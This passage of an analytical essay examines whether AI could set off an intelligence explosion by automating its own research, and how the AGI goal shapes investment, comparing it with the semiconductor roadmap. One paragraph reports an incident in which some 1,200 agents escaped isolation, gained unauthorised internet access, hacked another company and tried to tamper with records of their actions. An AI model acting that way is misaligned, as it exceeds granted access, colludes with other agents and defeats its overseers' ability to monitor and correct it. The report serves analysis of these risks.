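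Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can use a better program at once, whereas better chips take years of construction and manufacturing. They estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million AI researchers, with a possible tenfold error either way, while leading companies employ thousands. They reach this figure by dividing the roughly ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) that OpenAI can generate a day by the 500,000 or so that models produced in one test on research tasks lasting up to a working day. The calculation assumes that each AI works at the level of a human expert and costs no more to run than today's systems.

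*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 1959 passage in which I. J. Good expected a very short transition, since he thought that probably no "mechanical brain" would be really useful until it was near the critical size. He was wrong about this, because AI systems now do a growing part of AI research while people do the rest. A model of the feedback therefore has to allow for partial automation.

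### A simple model of self-improvement

Let A stand for the level of AI software and g for the rate at which it grows. Economists who study innovation often use an equation of this form:

g = θ · L^λ · A^(−β)

L is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate, and if researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better. Shah and colleagues and Chan and colleagues both use this equation for the case in which AI does all the research. For partial automation, suppose that people and AI combine as follows:

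L = H^(1−f) · A^f

H is human effort, and f, a number from 0 to 1, is the share of research that AI does. Putting the second equation into the first gives:

g = θ · H^(λ(1−f)) · A^(λf−β)

If H and f stay the same, better software raises the growth rate only when the exponent on A is positive, that is, when f exceeds β/λ. Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 1 and β is 0.8, so λ/β is 1.25. The tipping point is then f = 0.8.

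| Share of research done by AI (f) | Growth rate after A doubles, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.66 times |
| 0.5 | 0.81 times |
| 0.8 | the same |
| 0.9 | 1.07 times |
| 1.0 | 1.15 times |

If λ/β is below 1, there is no tipping point, because f would have to be greater than 1. Progress would slow down even if AI did all the research, unless people kept adding something else, such as computing power.

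Smooth progress can cross the tipping point without anyone noticing. At f = 0.79, doubling the software level lowers the growth rate by 0.7%, and at f = 0.81 it raises the growth rate by 0.7%. The difference between the two cases becomes large only after many doublings.

The tipping point also needn't coincide with AGI, however AGI is defined, because f concerns only AI research, and a system can excel at that without being general. Conversely, a system at Google DeepMind's "Competent" level might add little to AI research, which is done by a few thousand specialists.

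A measured speed-up also doesn't prove that AI has passed the tipping point. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and AI equivalent to 10,000 more. In the model, raising f from 0.5 to 0.6 increases research effort, and with it the growth rate, by about 26%. But f is still well below 0.8, so growth would start to slow again if f stopped rising.

### What the model leaves out

The formula for L assumes that enough AI can make up for any shortage of people, and it omits computing power. Both simplifications can make an explosion look easier than it is.

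Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the prospect of an intelligence explosion depends heavily on whether research labour can replace that computing power. An explosion looks possible if clever analysis can readily replace large experiments. Otherwise, extra AI researchers have to share the same chips, and research effort reaches a ceiling however many of them there are. An explosion would then require each improvement to make the next one easier to find (a β below zero). Under that condition, even a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion, which has not happened.

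Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already predict some things about large systems from very small ones, and might learn to do it better.

Some tasks may also stay with people. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only so far. For example, if the other work takes half of a team's time, instant coding would at most double what the team produces. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI that takes over more tasks as it improves. In this model, an explosion requires efficiency gains to add research capacity fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of new ideas,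 and the share of tasks that only people can do to shrink fast enough. Each condition has its own version of the ratio λ/β, and both ratios must exceed 1. So if that share shrinks too slowly, a company could not make up for it by running more copies of its AI.

Training data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, models avoid this limit by learning from their own successful attempts. AI agents can do the same in much of AI research because they can quickly test whether a change helped, but advances in biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. The feedback loop could therefore make AI even more uneven, with enormous gains in programming and modest ones elsewhere.

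### Estimates of the tipping point

Researchers have estimated λ/β from the history of particular kinds of software. The best data come from computer chess. Shah and colleagues report that Erdil and colleagues estimated the ratio for chess at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Taken at face value, this implies no tipping point, though 1 is only a little over one standard error away. The median estimates for computer vision and three other fields were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin.

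Ho and Whitfill later found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. In the simple model above, the ends of that range would put the tipping point at f = 0.83 and f = 0.53 respectively. But the 90% intervals, which Chan and colleagues give in a note, run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values at which no tipping point exists.

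The estimates could also be too high or too low. Computing power was growing very fast during the period of past progress, and if better chips caused some of that progress, the estimates are too high. Most of them also ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, which would make them too low. Economists have tested equations of this kind only against growth of a few per cent a year, which is far slower than growth in an explosion.

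Chan and colleagues calculate that, with average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β and with AI doing all the research, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This is the strongest numerical case for a break, but it assumes that the ratio stays constant and that no other bottleneck slows progress. Even so, the change would be spread over about a year and a half rather than happening on a single day.

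### How much AI research AI now does

Leading companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their work AI does. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

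OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar picture. Before June 2026, coding agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, the organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI believed it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. But high-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output, and people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

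None of these figures measures f in the model. Anthropic's 80% matches the tipping point in the example only by coincidence, because it covers code, which is only part of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, from research. The 26% figure is closer in meaning to f, but it counts only work that AI did almost alone and leaves out its help with everything else.

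It is also hard to estimate how much progress speeds up when researchers work faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written about an Anthropic model of spring 2026, offers a guess that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. A model by the AI Futures Project implies a figure nearer eight. Anthropic's estimate implied about forty, which Redwood Research found far too high. Because these guesses differ so much, outsiders learn more from measuring the pace of progress directly.

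Over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

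METR's conclusion is quite uncertain. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and it fell to 1.4 when the team included models from other companies. Much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

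Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration in AI progress. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and can plausibly attribute this to AI. In early November the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

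Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In the model, acceleration compounds only past the tipping point, and a doubled pace does not show that this point has been reached. Anthropic's automated share, f, was rising quickly during the period, which in the model speeds up progress even below the tipping point. Progress has also changed pace before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in a broad index of abilities to April 2024 and connects it with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but were probably approaching it.

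### How fast an explosion could go

When λ/β is above 1 and AI does all the research, the equation reaches infinity on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. He points out that AI improves in steps, because people or AI must design, train and test each new version. He calls the time this cycle takes the generation time.

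If the generation time has a minimum, only a limited number of steps can happen before any given date, so ability can't become infinite by then, however much each step adds. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough. In a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of their computers in two years, then again in one year, then in six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings happen within that time. No real laboratory could keep up that pace. Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and although companies can improve a model between runs, every method takes some time.

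Growth can still be extremely fast without a singularity. Ord describes an ability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern lasted a year, the ability would grow about 310-fold, compared with about threefold at a steady 10% a month. The curve would never become vertical, so rising growth rates alone are not a sign of an approaching singularity.

Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. At first, ability grows at the pace human researchers can manage. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls and growth speeds up. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth settles at a much higher rate, and later it flattens out as the system nears some limit, perhaps in its hardware, training data or type of algorithm. If this is right, the sudden change would be a shift from one steady rate of growth to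 another, and how sudden it felt would depend on how long the shift took and how high the limit was.

The limit of an intelligence explosion could be far from perfect intelligence, and might not even be above human level in every field. Ord argues that a system with unlimited computing power might still do poorly where nobody can automatically check the quality of its answers. He also argues that if METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete became infinite, the system would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test but could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. An intelligence explosion could therefore end without producing AGI, at least under definitions that require those abilities.

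Overall, he thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion, but that the possibility is credible enough to prepare for. He doubts that coding is the main obstacle in AI research, since people also have to choose worthwhile experiments and invent new kinds of system. AI researchers surveyed for a 2024 paper also tended to think an explosion was unlikely. Shah and colleagues report that the surveyed researchers' median probability of explosive growth was 20% two years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

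### Why Google DeepMind expects no large jumps

Google DeepMind's safety plan of April 2025, by Shah and colleagues, relies on an assumption of "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI abilities rise fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. Abilities could still leap within months if AI suddenly multiplied research effort, because the assumption ties progress to these inputs rather than to time. For this reason, Shah and colleagues single out the point at which AI can do expert-level AI research as a notable threshold, and see a significant chance that crossing it would bring a large jump in abilities over a short time.

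Their first argument comes from the history of technology. AI Impacts, a research group, searched for cases of extremely rapid progress on measures that people were trying to improve. It measured each jump by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. For instance, if a machine's record had been rising by one unit a year and a new design raised it by 120 at once, the jump would be 120 years. Shah and colleagues report that the study found several jumps of more than a century. Because the search was so extensive, Katja Grace of AI Impacts concluded that such jumps are rare and that one in AI is fairly unlikely.

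The reason may be that large research fields consist of many smaller problems. If one team makes a breakthrough on one problem, the remaining problems soon limit the field's overall progress. This reasoning fits AI, on which companies spend billions of dollars, but it is weaker if a completely new approach replaces the current one, as Shah and colleagues accept. The historical record is also a poor guide to how much AI could speed up its own development, because few past technologies could have taken over their inventors' work.

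Their evidence from AI itself is more direct. When researchers average results over many tasks, they can predict performance fairly well from computing power. In one study, they predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point from experiments that used a twentieth of the computing power. Results on single tasks jump more often, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which performance rose from chance to above 90% in one step. In both cases they describe, that step was a roughly tenfold increase in computing power, so intermediate models might have shown a smoother rise.

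Some jumps come from how tests are scored. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, a model can improve steadily for a long time and still score zero, much as the accounting program described earlier was useless to companies until it was very reliable. But Shah and colleagues concede that this doesn't solve the problem, since users often care about that all-or-nothing result.

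Shah and colleagues think the best argument for a future jump is a threshold effect, in which many abilities might appear at once when reasoning reaches some level of coherence. They expect such effects to matter little, since other technologies have thresholds too and large jumps in them are still rare. In one small precedent, asking a model to reason step by step began to help only once models had reached a certain size. But average performance with this method rose smoothly, and the threshold was merely the point at which the method overtook the older one.

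The leap in ARC-AGI-3 scores in 2026 is a striking exception. But it involved one kind of puzzle and came partly from software settings, so it does not refute a claim about general ability. It does illustrate a danger that Shah and colleagues raise themselves. Someone outside a company might discover a better way of using a model already on sale, and many users would then gain new abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

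Approximate continuity is therefore a well-supported assumption, but it does not settle whether reaching AGI would bring a sudden change. It gives good reason to doubt that a slightly larger model will suddenly be able to do everything. It still allows very rapid change once AI does the research, so safety teams cannot rely on it to give them enough time. Shah and colleagues answer that AI would also have to do much of the safety work, so checking could speed up along with development.

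### Slow diffusion, and the difference between capability and power

Faster research would not change the wider world at once. Narayanan and Kapoor base their case against AGI as a milestone largely on this point, and AI Snake Oil explains it by contrasting AGI with nuclear weapons. The atomic bomb was unmistakable and had an immediate effect, helping to end the Second World War quickly and then reshaping world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to have no immediate impact and consider even its long-term economic effect uncertain. For the same reasons, they oppose a government project to build it.

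Diffusion causes the delay. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread because compans had to develop useful products, train their workers and reorganise, and societies had to adapt their laws and habits. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged below 3%, and it was remarkable because it lasted. Narayanan and Kapoor add that steam power alone would not have been enough, since the Romans had it and did not have an industrial revolution. They also think that as AI makes some tasks cheap, people will move to tasks it cannot yet do, so even AI that outperforms people at most of today's valuable work need not cause mass unemployment.

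Some of what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 is out of date. They wrote that o3 could handle only tasks in which errors have minor consequences, and could not operate independently in the real world. By August 2026, Wiblin could report in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that models completed software tasks that take a professional a full day, and that AI managers were running a real café and a shop, including the staff, suppliers and paperwork. Narayanan and Kapoor also called the idea that rapid gains in ability bring rapid economic effects "completely inconsistent" with AI's past and present. Wiblin puts the annualised growth of Anthropic's revenue at 8,400%. Revenue is not the same as economic benefit, but this growth shows that many customers did not take decades to start buying AI.

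However, the gap between ability and usefulness has not closed. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that ranked highest on its index of abilities. Wiblin counts the difference between tidy and messy tasks among the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. So the diffusion argument still holds for much of the economy, though the delays may be shorter than originally expected.

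The argument that slow adoption would prevent a sudden change has much less force inside AI companies. Self-improvement requires only a few firms to adopt AI, and within a few months the agents at OpenAI went from working fewer hours than the human staff to working three times as many. Narayanan and Kapoor have other doubts about self-improvement, such as the cost of computing power and researchers' tendency to concentrate on popular ideas. But they accept that they could be wrong, and they want early-warning systems for self-improvement. They also note that AGI and recursive self-improvement could each exist without the other, as the simple model implies.

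An AI capability could also do great damage while only a few people use it, before defences are in place. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that fears of catastrophe confuse capability with power. Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it a task, and power is its ability to change its surroundings. In AI Snake Oil they apply this distinction to Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI", which begins with capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, and goes on to powers, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. A system has these powers only if people give it the necessary access. They argue that people can keep refusing that access however capable AI becomes,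 and that businesses have good commercial reasons not to use AI without oversight.

The distinction is sound, but an incident in July 2026 showed that people do not always control how much power a system has. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks that each was supposed to complete in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. They had used their capabilities to acquire power. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and tightened its security. This response supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can restrict AI, but it came after the agents had broken out.

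## How a distant goal organises research and money

The goal of AGI already affects decisions, whatever happens when it arrives. Companies raise money to build it, and researchers choose problems and employers with it in mind. The focusing view depends on such effects. A goal can be useful even to people who never reach it. A runner who trains for a marathon and then misses the race is still fitter. But a goal can also attract effort without directing it, so defenders of the focusing view have to show that AGI directs effort, not just that people talk about it and fund it.

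### How a promise becomes a requirement

The sociology of expectations is the study of how claims about future technology change what people do now. Its central idea is that promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) takes this account from *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006).

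Harro van Lente, who co-wrote the 2006 article, had studied the process in the 1990s in membrane technology, the fine filtering of liquids and gases. The engineers he met often asked what Shell was planning, what Japan was funding and how far companies in California had got, rather than starting with a problem and looking for a solution, as the standard picture has it. He concluded that new technologies begin with a promise, which turns into a requirement as people respond to it. Someone describes membranes as a promising field, funders set money aside, and colleagues take an interest. Competitors notice the activity and start their own programmes for fear of falling behind. People then cite those programmes as proof that the field is real, and a firm that stays out has to explain why. One interviewee cited van Lente's own research as a reason to take membranes seriously, since a university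 was now describing their history.

A promise of this kind can influence four sorts of decision:

- People select problems. Once they have a goal, whatever stands in its way becomes worth studying. If a filter has to work in a hot chimney, for example, heat resistance becomes a research topic.
- Separate groups coordinate. A materials laboratory and a pump maker can prepare for the same product without a contract, because both expect it. Joly and Le Renard (2021) describe how promises align many people's expectations and make a new technology look necessary.
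- Managers justify budgets. They can defend spending on a new material by pointing to the promise of membranes, and defend membranes by pointing to the general belief in technological progress. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, consider promises crucial when nobody has yet shown that a technology is useful and investors must keep paying.
- Organisations recruit. Students and engineers train for work that they expect to exist, and their arrival makes it more likely to exist.

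Rising investment in a promised technology does not guarantee success, and it is weak evidence that the technology is getting closer. Developers have worked on advanced biomass gasification, which turns plant matter into fuel gas, since the late 1970s. *Biomass boom or bubble* (2016) reconstructs two cycles of hype and disappointment in the field, and a period of slower, contested development. Expectations followed changes in outside circumstances more than technical progress.

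### Moore's law as a shared target

Moore's law is a standard example of a forecast that helped bring about what it predicted. In April 1965 Gordon Moore, then at the chip maker Fairchild and later a founder of Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore revised the forecast in 1975 to a doubling every two years, and it became a self-fulfilling prophecy that drove the industry. Mollick (2006) adds that the "law" was a sequence of related laws, and that foreign competition helped establish it as a fact in the industry.

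In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explains why chip companies needed a shared target. Making a chip takes many steps that depend on each other, and different companies supply the tools and materials for each. These companies have to plan changes long before the new chip exists, without seeing all of each other's plans. A shared target lets each company know what to aim for.

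Belief in a target can make it come true. Suppose a new chip needs equipment from five suppliers, and each recovers its investment only if the other four are ready on time. If a supplier gives each of the others an independent 70% chance of being ready, the chance that all four will be ready is about 24%. If a public schedule raises its confidence in each to 95%, that chance rises to about 81%. A supplier that wants better than even odds will invest only if it believes the schedule. Since all five reason this way, their belief in the schedule makes it more likely to be met.

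The industry wrote such a schedule in the 1990s. Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, give an insiders' account from SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers. In November 1992 about 200 people from industry, government and universities met in Texas for three days, with Moore as chair. Eleven working groups covered subjects such as lithography, which prints circuit patterns on silicon, and packaging. Their roadmap set targets for the next 15 years, including these:

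| Target | 1992 | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest feature (thousandths of a millimetre) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Bits on a memory chip | 16 million | 64 million | 256 million | 1 billion | 4 billion | 16 billion |
| Processing cost per square centimetre | $4.00 | $3.90 | $3.80 | $3.70 | $3.60 | $3.50 |

The memory target quadruples every three years, so it grows by a factor of about 1,000 in 15 years. At Moore's 1975 rate, it would have grown by a factor of only about 180. People called both rates Moore's law, and Mody notes that they repeatedly reformulated the law to keep it accurate.

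The roadmap changed particular decisions. The working groups divided up the cost of processing a wafer, the silicon disc that factories cut into chips, and allotted 35% to lithography. Companies used the targets to rank investments, and the US government used them to set research funding priorities. The 1992 exercise also concluded that the industry's investment in manufacturing was out of balance with its investment in design, testing and packaging. SEMATECH's board responded by starting work on the neglected areas in 1993.

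Nearly 300 people revised the semiconductor roadmap in 1994. They chose a wafer diameter of 300 millimetres, replacing the earlier range of 200 to 400, and relaxed the 2004 target for feature size from 0.12 to 0.13 microns. Spencer and Seidel put the cost of the process at about $1 million a year and admit that any roadmap is out of date as soon as it is written. The effort became international in 1998 and continued until 2016, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan.

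Some writers doubt that the shared target drove progress in chips. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* sets out the view that the exponential curve comes from the technology itself, since solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing improved in a similar way. On this view, engineers on another planet would also have cut costs exponentially, though the pace may depend on the society. The comparison shows that a smooth curve alone does not prove coordination. But Spencer and Seidel document companies and officials planning by the roadmap, so the target probably affected who invested in what, and when, even if chips would have improved without it.

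The target also served Intel's interests. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore and his associates promoted the law because Intel could keep to it only if other companies developed the necessary materials and equipment. They also set up the roadmaps, and by managing them skilfully they helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

### How AGI compares with the chip roadmap

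Chip makers had one measurable quantity to improve, interim targets with dates, and a shared procedure for revising those targets. People working towards AGI have much less of each.

Nobody can count progress towards AGI the way engineers could count the components on a chip. Even a percentage score depends heavily on the choice of average, as Fourati's calculation showed. The computing power used in training and METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete are better candidates for an AI equivalent of Moore's law. Researchers can plot either over time and plan around the trend. But they can do this without mentioning AGI, so the usefulness of these measures is not evidence that the concept is useful.

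AGI also lacks a reliable date around which a supplier could schedule a factory. The chip roadmap, by contrast, gave a maker of lithography machines a feature size to reach by 1998. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes a large survey in which experts' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. In a survey one year earlier, it was 2060. Some heads of leading laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. OpenAI's aim of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is much closer to a roadmap target, because it specifies an ability and a date, but it is one company's plan.

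AI companies do not revise the goal together, and each can change its definition of AGI or its dates alone. The chip engineers debated their roadmap in an open meeting and gave away the results. They could do this because they cooperated on groundwork and competed on products, whereas AI companies compete over AGI itself. Sarma and colleagues find that outsiders lack independent checks on the most influential forecasting models, and that too few forecasts have reached their predicted dates for anyone to judge the forecasters' record.

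Forecasts of AGI may still shape what they predict, which Sarma and colleagues list among the limitations of current methods. If investors believe that AGI is near, they pay for more computing power, which may bring it nearer. An alarming forecast could delay AGI if governments believed it and slowed development. But these forecasts do not specify what a chip supplier or a university laboratory should have ready by which year, so they are likely to raise or lower the total effort more than they coordinate it.

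### From the Dartmouth proposal to company missions

AI researchers have used a distant goal in this way since the field began. In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and their proposal introduced the term "artificial intelligence". They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

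All four mechanisms appear in the proposal. The conjecture brought together people from Dartmouth, Harvard, IBM and Bell Telephone Laboratories, and helped them select problems, including language, networks of artificial neurons and self-improving machines. They used it to justify a request to the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500, and to recruit about ten researchers for two months. They were far too optimistic about their progress towards the goal, hoping for a significant advance on at least one of the problems in a single summer. But the problems they chose occupied the field for decades, so a goal can help people choose well even when they badly misjudge how far away it is.

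The sums are now much larger. OpenAI declared in 2018 that its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) reports that Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with the company in January 2023. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, explicitly to fund AGI research, in a round led by SoftBank that was the largest ever for a private technology start-up.

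These figures do not show how much of the money the goal attracted. ChatGPT was already popular in 2025, and an investor could have expected good returns from selling it even without AGI. We would need to know what investors would have paid if OpenAI had promised only better software to separate the two motives. The contract in which Microsoft and OpenAI attached legal consequences to AGI is more direct evidence that the concept affected a deal.

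Evidence for the other mechanisms in modern AI is patchier. Altman's account of asking how each finished system falls short of AGI describes how one company chooses problems. The label's adoption in the early 2000s probably helped recruitment, since researchers who wanted broadly capable machines could use it to find each other. Evidence of coordination between companies is the hardest to find, for the reasons the comparison with chips suggests.

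### What the critical studies found

Critics accept that the promise of AGI moves people and money, but object to how. Belsunces Gonçalves calls the process "deep hype". Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but deep hype promises that civilisation will be transformed at some undefined time, so nobody can check its promises now. Using statements by AGI's leading promoters, Belsunces Gonçalves identifies nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will come and what it will be worth. The other five concern its consequences for governance, the economy, geopolitics, human survival and ethics.

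Vagueness matters most for judging the focusing view. A narrowly defined technology such as insulin either works or fails, and its promoters find it hard to recover from failure, but people who promise something vague can change the plan and keep their supporters. Investors with different hopes can also support the same vague project. AGI may therefore attract money partly because it could mean so many things, and for the same reason it may be a poor guide to how to spend that money.

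The evidence for the broader argument is weaker. Belsunces Gonçalves does not explain how the statements were chosen, and dates an open letter from March 2023 to six days after a Senate hearing that took place in May. The paper describes AGI as an "ever-receding" horizon, yet it cites Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Legg gave the same odds for minimal AGI many years later, and the median date in expert surveys has moved closer. The claim that AGI is technically infeasible has also become much harder to defend since 2025.

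Barkett compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's runs to about 1,000 words and Amodei's to about 10,000, but Barkett finds the same four moves in both:

- The writer disclaims the role of prophet and then makes prophecies. Amodei criticises leaders who talk about AI like prophets, and goes on to predict a doubling of the human lifespan.
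- He presents advanced AI as the next stage of history. Altman moves from the Stone Age to the "Intelligence Age" in two sentences.
- He concedes some risks without letting them alter the optimistic conclusion.
- He makes his company seem indispensable while hardly mentioning its commercial interests.

Barkett infers that the similarity comes at least partly from the position the two companies share, since their leaders have different styles and reasons to set themselves apart. Two essays are too few to establish this. The heads of the companies wrote both essays within weeks of each other, as visions of the future for the general public, so the genre or imitation might explain much of the resemblance. Barkett allows that imitation and market pressures may have contributed, and has no company in a different position for comparison. The observation about what the essays omit is better supported.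 On Barkett's reading, neither essay discusses a future in which AI develops at a different pace or under other institutions. Readers who accept the future they describe therefore get no help in choosing how to reach it.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare how three texts describe the future, the social order, the role of science and people's power to change course. The texts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could cause human extinction; the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev find that all three texts treat the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy, which is a halt to development for MIRI, freer markets for Andreessen and control by affected communities for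 the Distributed AI Research Institute.

Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in government policy. For example, a 2023 US executive order used the amount of computing power as a trigger for regulation, which they think reflects an assumption that more computing power means more danger. They say they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers. The MIRI text is from 2025, so it cannot have influenced the order, though older versions of the same ideas might have.

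A close reading can show what a text claims and omits, and whether several texts share a pattern. Barkett acknowledges that it cannot show whether readers believed the texts or would have acted differently without them. To find that out, researchers need interviews, records of decisions, or a comparison between people who did and did not adopt the idea. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe a study by Bakiner that comes closer by analysing 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act. Those responses reached the lawmakers' consultation, but that does not show that they persuaded anyone. Spencer and Seidel's history of the chip roadmap has the kind of evidence that the AGI studies lack, because it describes a board that changed its programme in 1993 as a result of a 1992 finding.

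### A test for the focusing view

A goal focuses effort only if people can use it to rank their options and can correct it as they work toward it. Attracting money and enthusiasm doesn't show that a goal focuses effort, since a goal that justifies every project will attract both.

Suppose a laboratory can fund only one of three projects: better long-term memory, more reliable office assistants or more dexterous robot hands. The goal of building AGI does not settle the choice, because supporters of each project can say that general intelligence requires it. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues settles it in favour of memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero, and gives no points for robot hands. OpenAI's definition might favour the office assistants, if they would take over more paid work. Two laboratories that both say they are building AGI could therefore rank the projects in opposite orders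 if they use different definitions.

To correct a goal, people need to decide in advance what result would change their plans, when they will check for it and who can make the change. For example, a laboratory might move its money elsewhere if, after a year, its system still cannot recall a conversation from the previous week. No result this year could count against the claim that AGI will arrive eventually, so that claim gives people no point at which to change their plans.

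Even the chip industry met this condition only in part. In 1994 many experts doubted that Moore's law could hold for another 15 years, but the planners kept the old pace because they could not agree on a slower one. They could correct the wafer size and the budgets, but not the pace. Mody observes that even chief executives felt locked in, because they believed that their competitors were. Companies racing towards AGI could become locked in the same way, with less agreement about the goal.

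Google DeepMind's levels of AGI could pass the test if someone created the standard set of tasks they lack and developers changed their plans in response to the results. OpenAI's target of an automated researcher already ranks research skills above other abilities, and people will be able to check in March 2028 whether the company has met it. A fundraising pitch that promises AGI without a definition or a date fails the test, however much money it raises, because it doesn't rank abilities and can't be checked.

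## Whether AGI is a good goal to organise research around

A goal can direct effort well and still be a bad goal. If a city told its planners to get as many cars as possible through the centre every hour, they could rank projects and measure progress, but they might produce a centre that nobody wants to visit. Defenders of the focusing view therefore have to show that research goes better with AGI as its goal than with other goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the most detailed case that it goes worse.

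### Six traps

They wrote for AI researchers, and their argument has three premises:

- Researchers should be able to justify their goals on scientific, engineering or social grounds, and they have a special duty to help other people tell hype from reality.
- Six "traps" already make it hard to choose such goals.
- Treating AGI as the field's main goal makes all six worse.

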